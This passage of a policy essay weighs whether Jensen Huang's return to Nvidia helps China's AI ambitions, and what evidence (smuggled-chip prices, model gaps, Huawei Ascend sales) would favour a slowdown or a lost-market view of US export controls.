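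### Would Huang's return help China?

Castro began his November article by warning that the affair could hurt the United States far more than China. *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, takes the opposite position in its title. It asks whether Huang will still support China's AI ambitions once he is back at Nvidia.

That support included his lobbying for licensed sales, but if the estimates of rented computing power are right, Nvidia's sales to data centres in Southeast Asia mattered more. A Wall Street Journal article credits Huang with building the "backdoor route" through giant data centres in Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, objects that most of what the article describes is a system the US government chose.

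Huang defended licensed sales again in December, but by then Nvidia had told foreign firms that rent out its chips to install tracking software. His lobbying will also be less useful to China while senators question his honesty and Congress considers whether to write the limits into law.

*Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that Chinese shares lagged the global rally when Huang was reinstated, as investors bet that he could no longer connect China and the United States as he used to. Washington also blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary the same day, so Huang may have had little to do with the market reaction.

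The title's claim holds only if Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips. If Huawei could replace them within a year or two, losing Huang's help would only inconvenience China, and Nvidia would suffer more. For now, the production figures favour AEI's view.

### Evidence that would favour each prediction

The price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China would be strong evidence of whether developers there have a good substitute. If controls reduced the supply and the price rose sharply, they would evidently have none, as the slowdown argument predicts. If the supply fell and the price stayed flat or dropped, they would probably be switching to Chinese chips. Dealers' prices are hard to collect, but reporters have found them before.

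A growing gap between Chinese and American models, particularly on private tests, would also favour the slowdown argument. But Parekh points out that American companies have been trying to stop distillation at the same time as Washington restricts smuggled and rented chips. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the cause may be less distillation rather than fewer chips. Researchers could look for signs that depend more directly on hardware, such as Chinese companies rationing access to their models or postponing large training runs.

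The lost-market argument would be stronger if Huawei beat Epoch AI's forecast of its output, or if a leading Chinese laboratory trained a model as good as Kimi entirely on domestic chips. Large sales of Huawei's Ascend chips to the Gulf or Southeast Asia would be stronger evidence still, because Beijing can't order buyers there to choose Huawei as it can Chinese companies. The argument would also need evidence from Nvidia's accounts of unsold stock or cuts in research.

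Both predictions could come true at different times. Tighter controls on renting and smuggling chips could hold back Chinese developers in 2027 and still help Huawei win customers from Nvidia in the 2030s. People who expect AI to change the military balance within a few years would accept that tradeoff, while those who expect a contest lasting decades would be much less willing to. Figures about chips are unlikely to change either group's mind.
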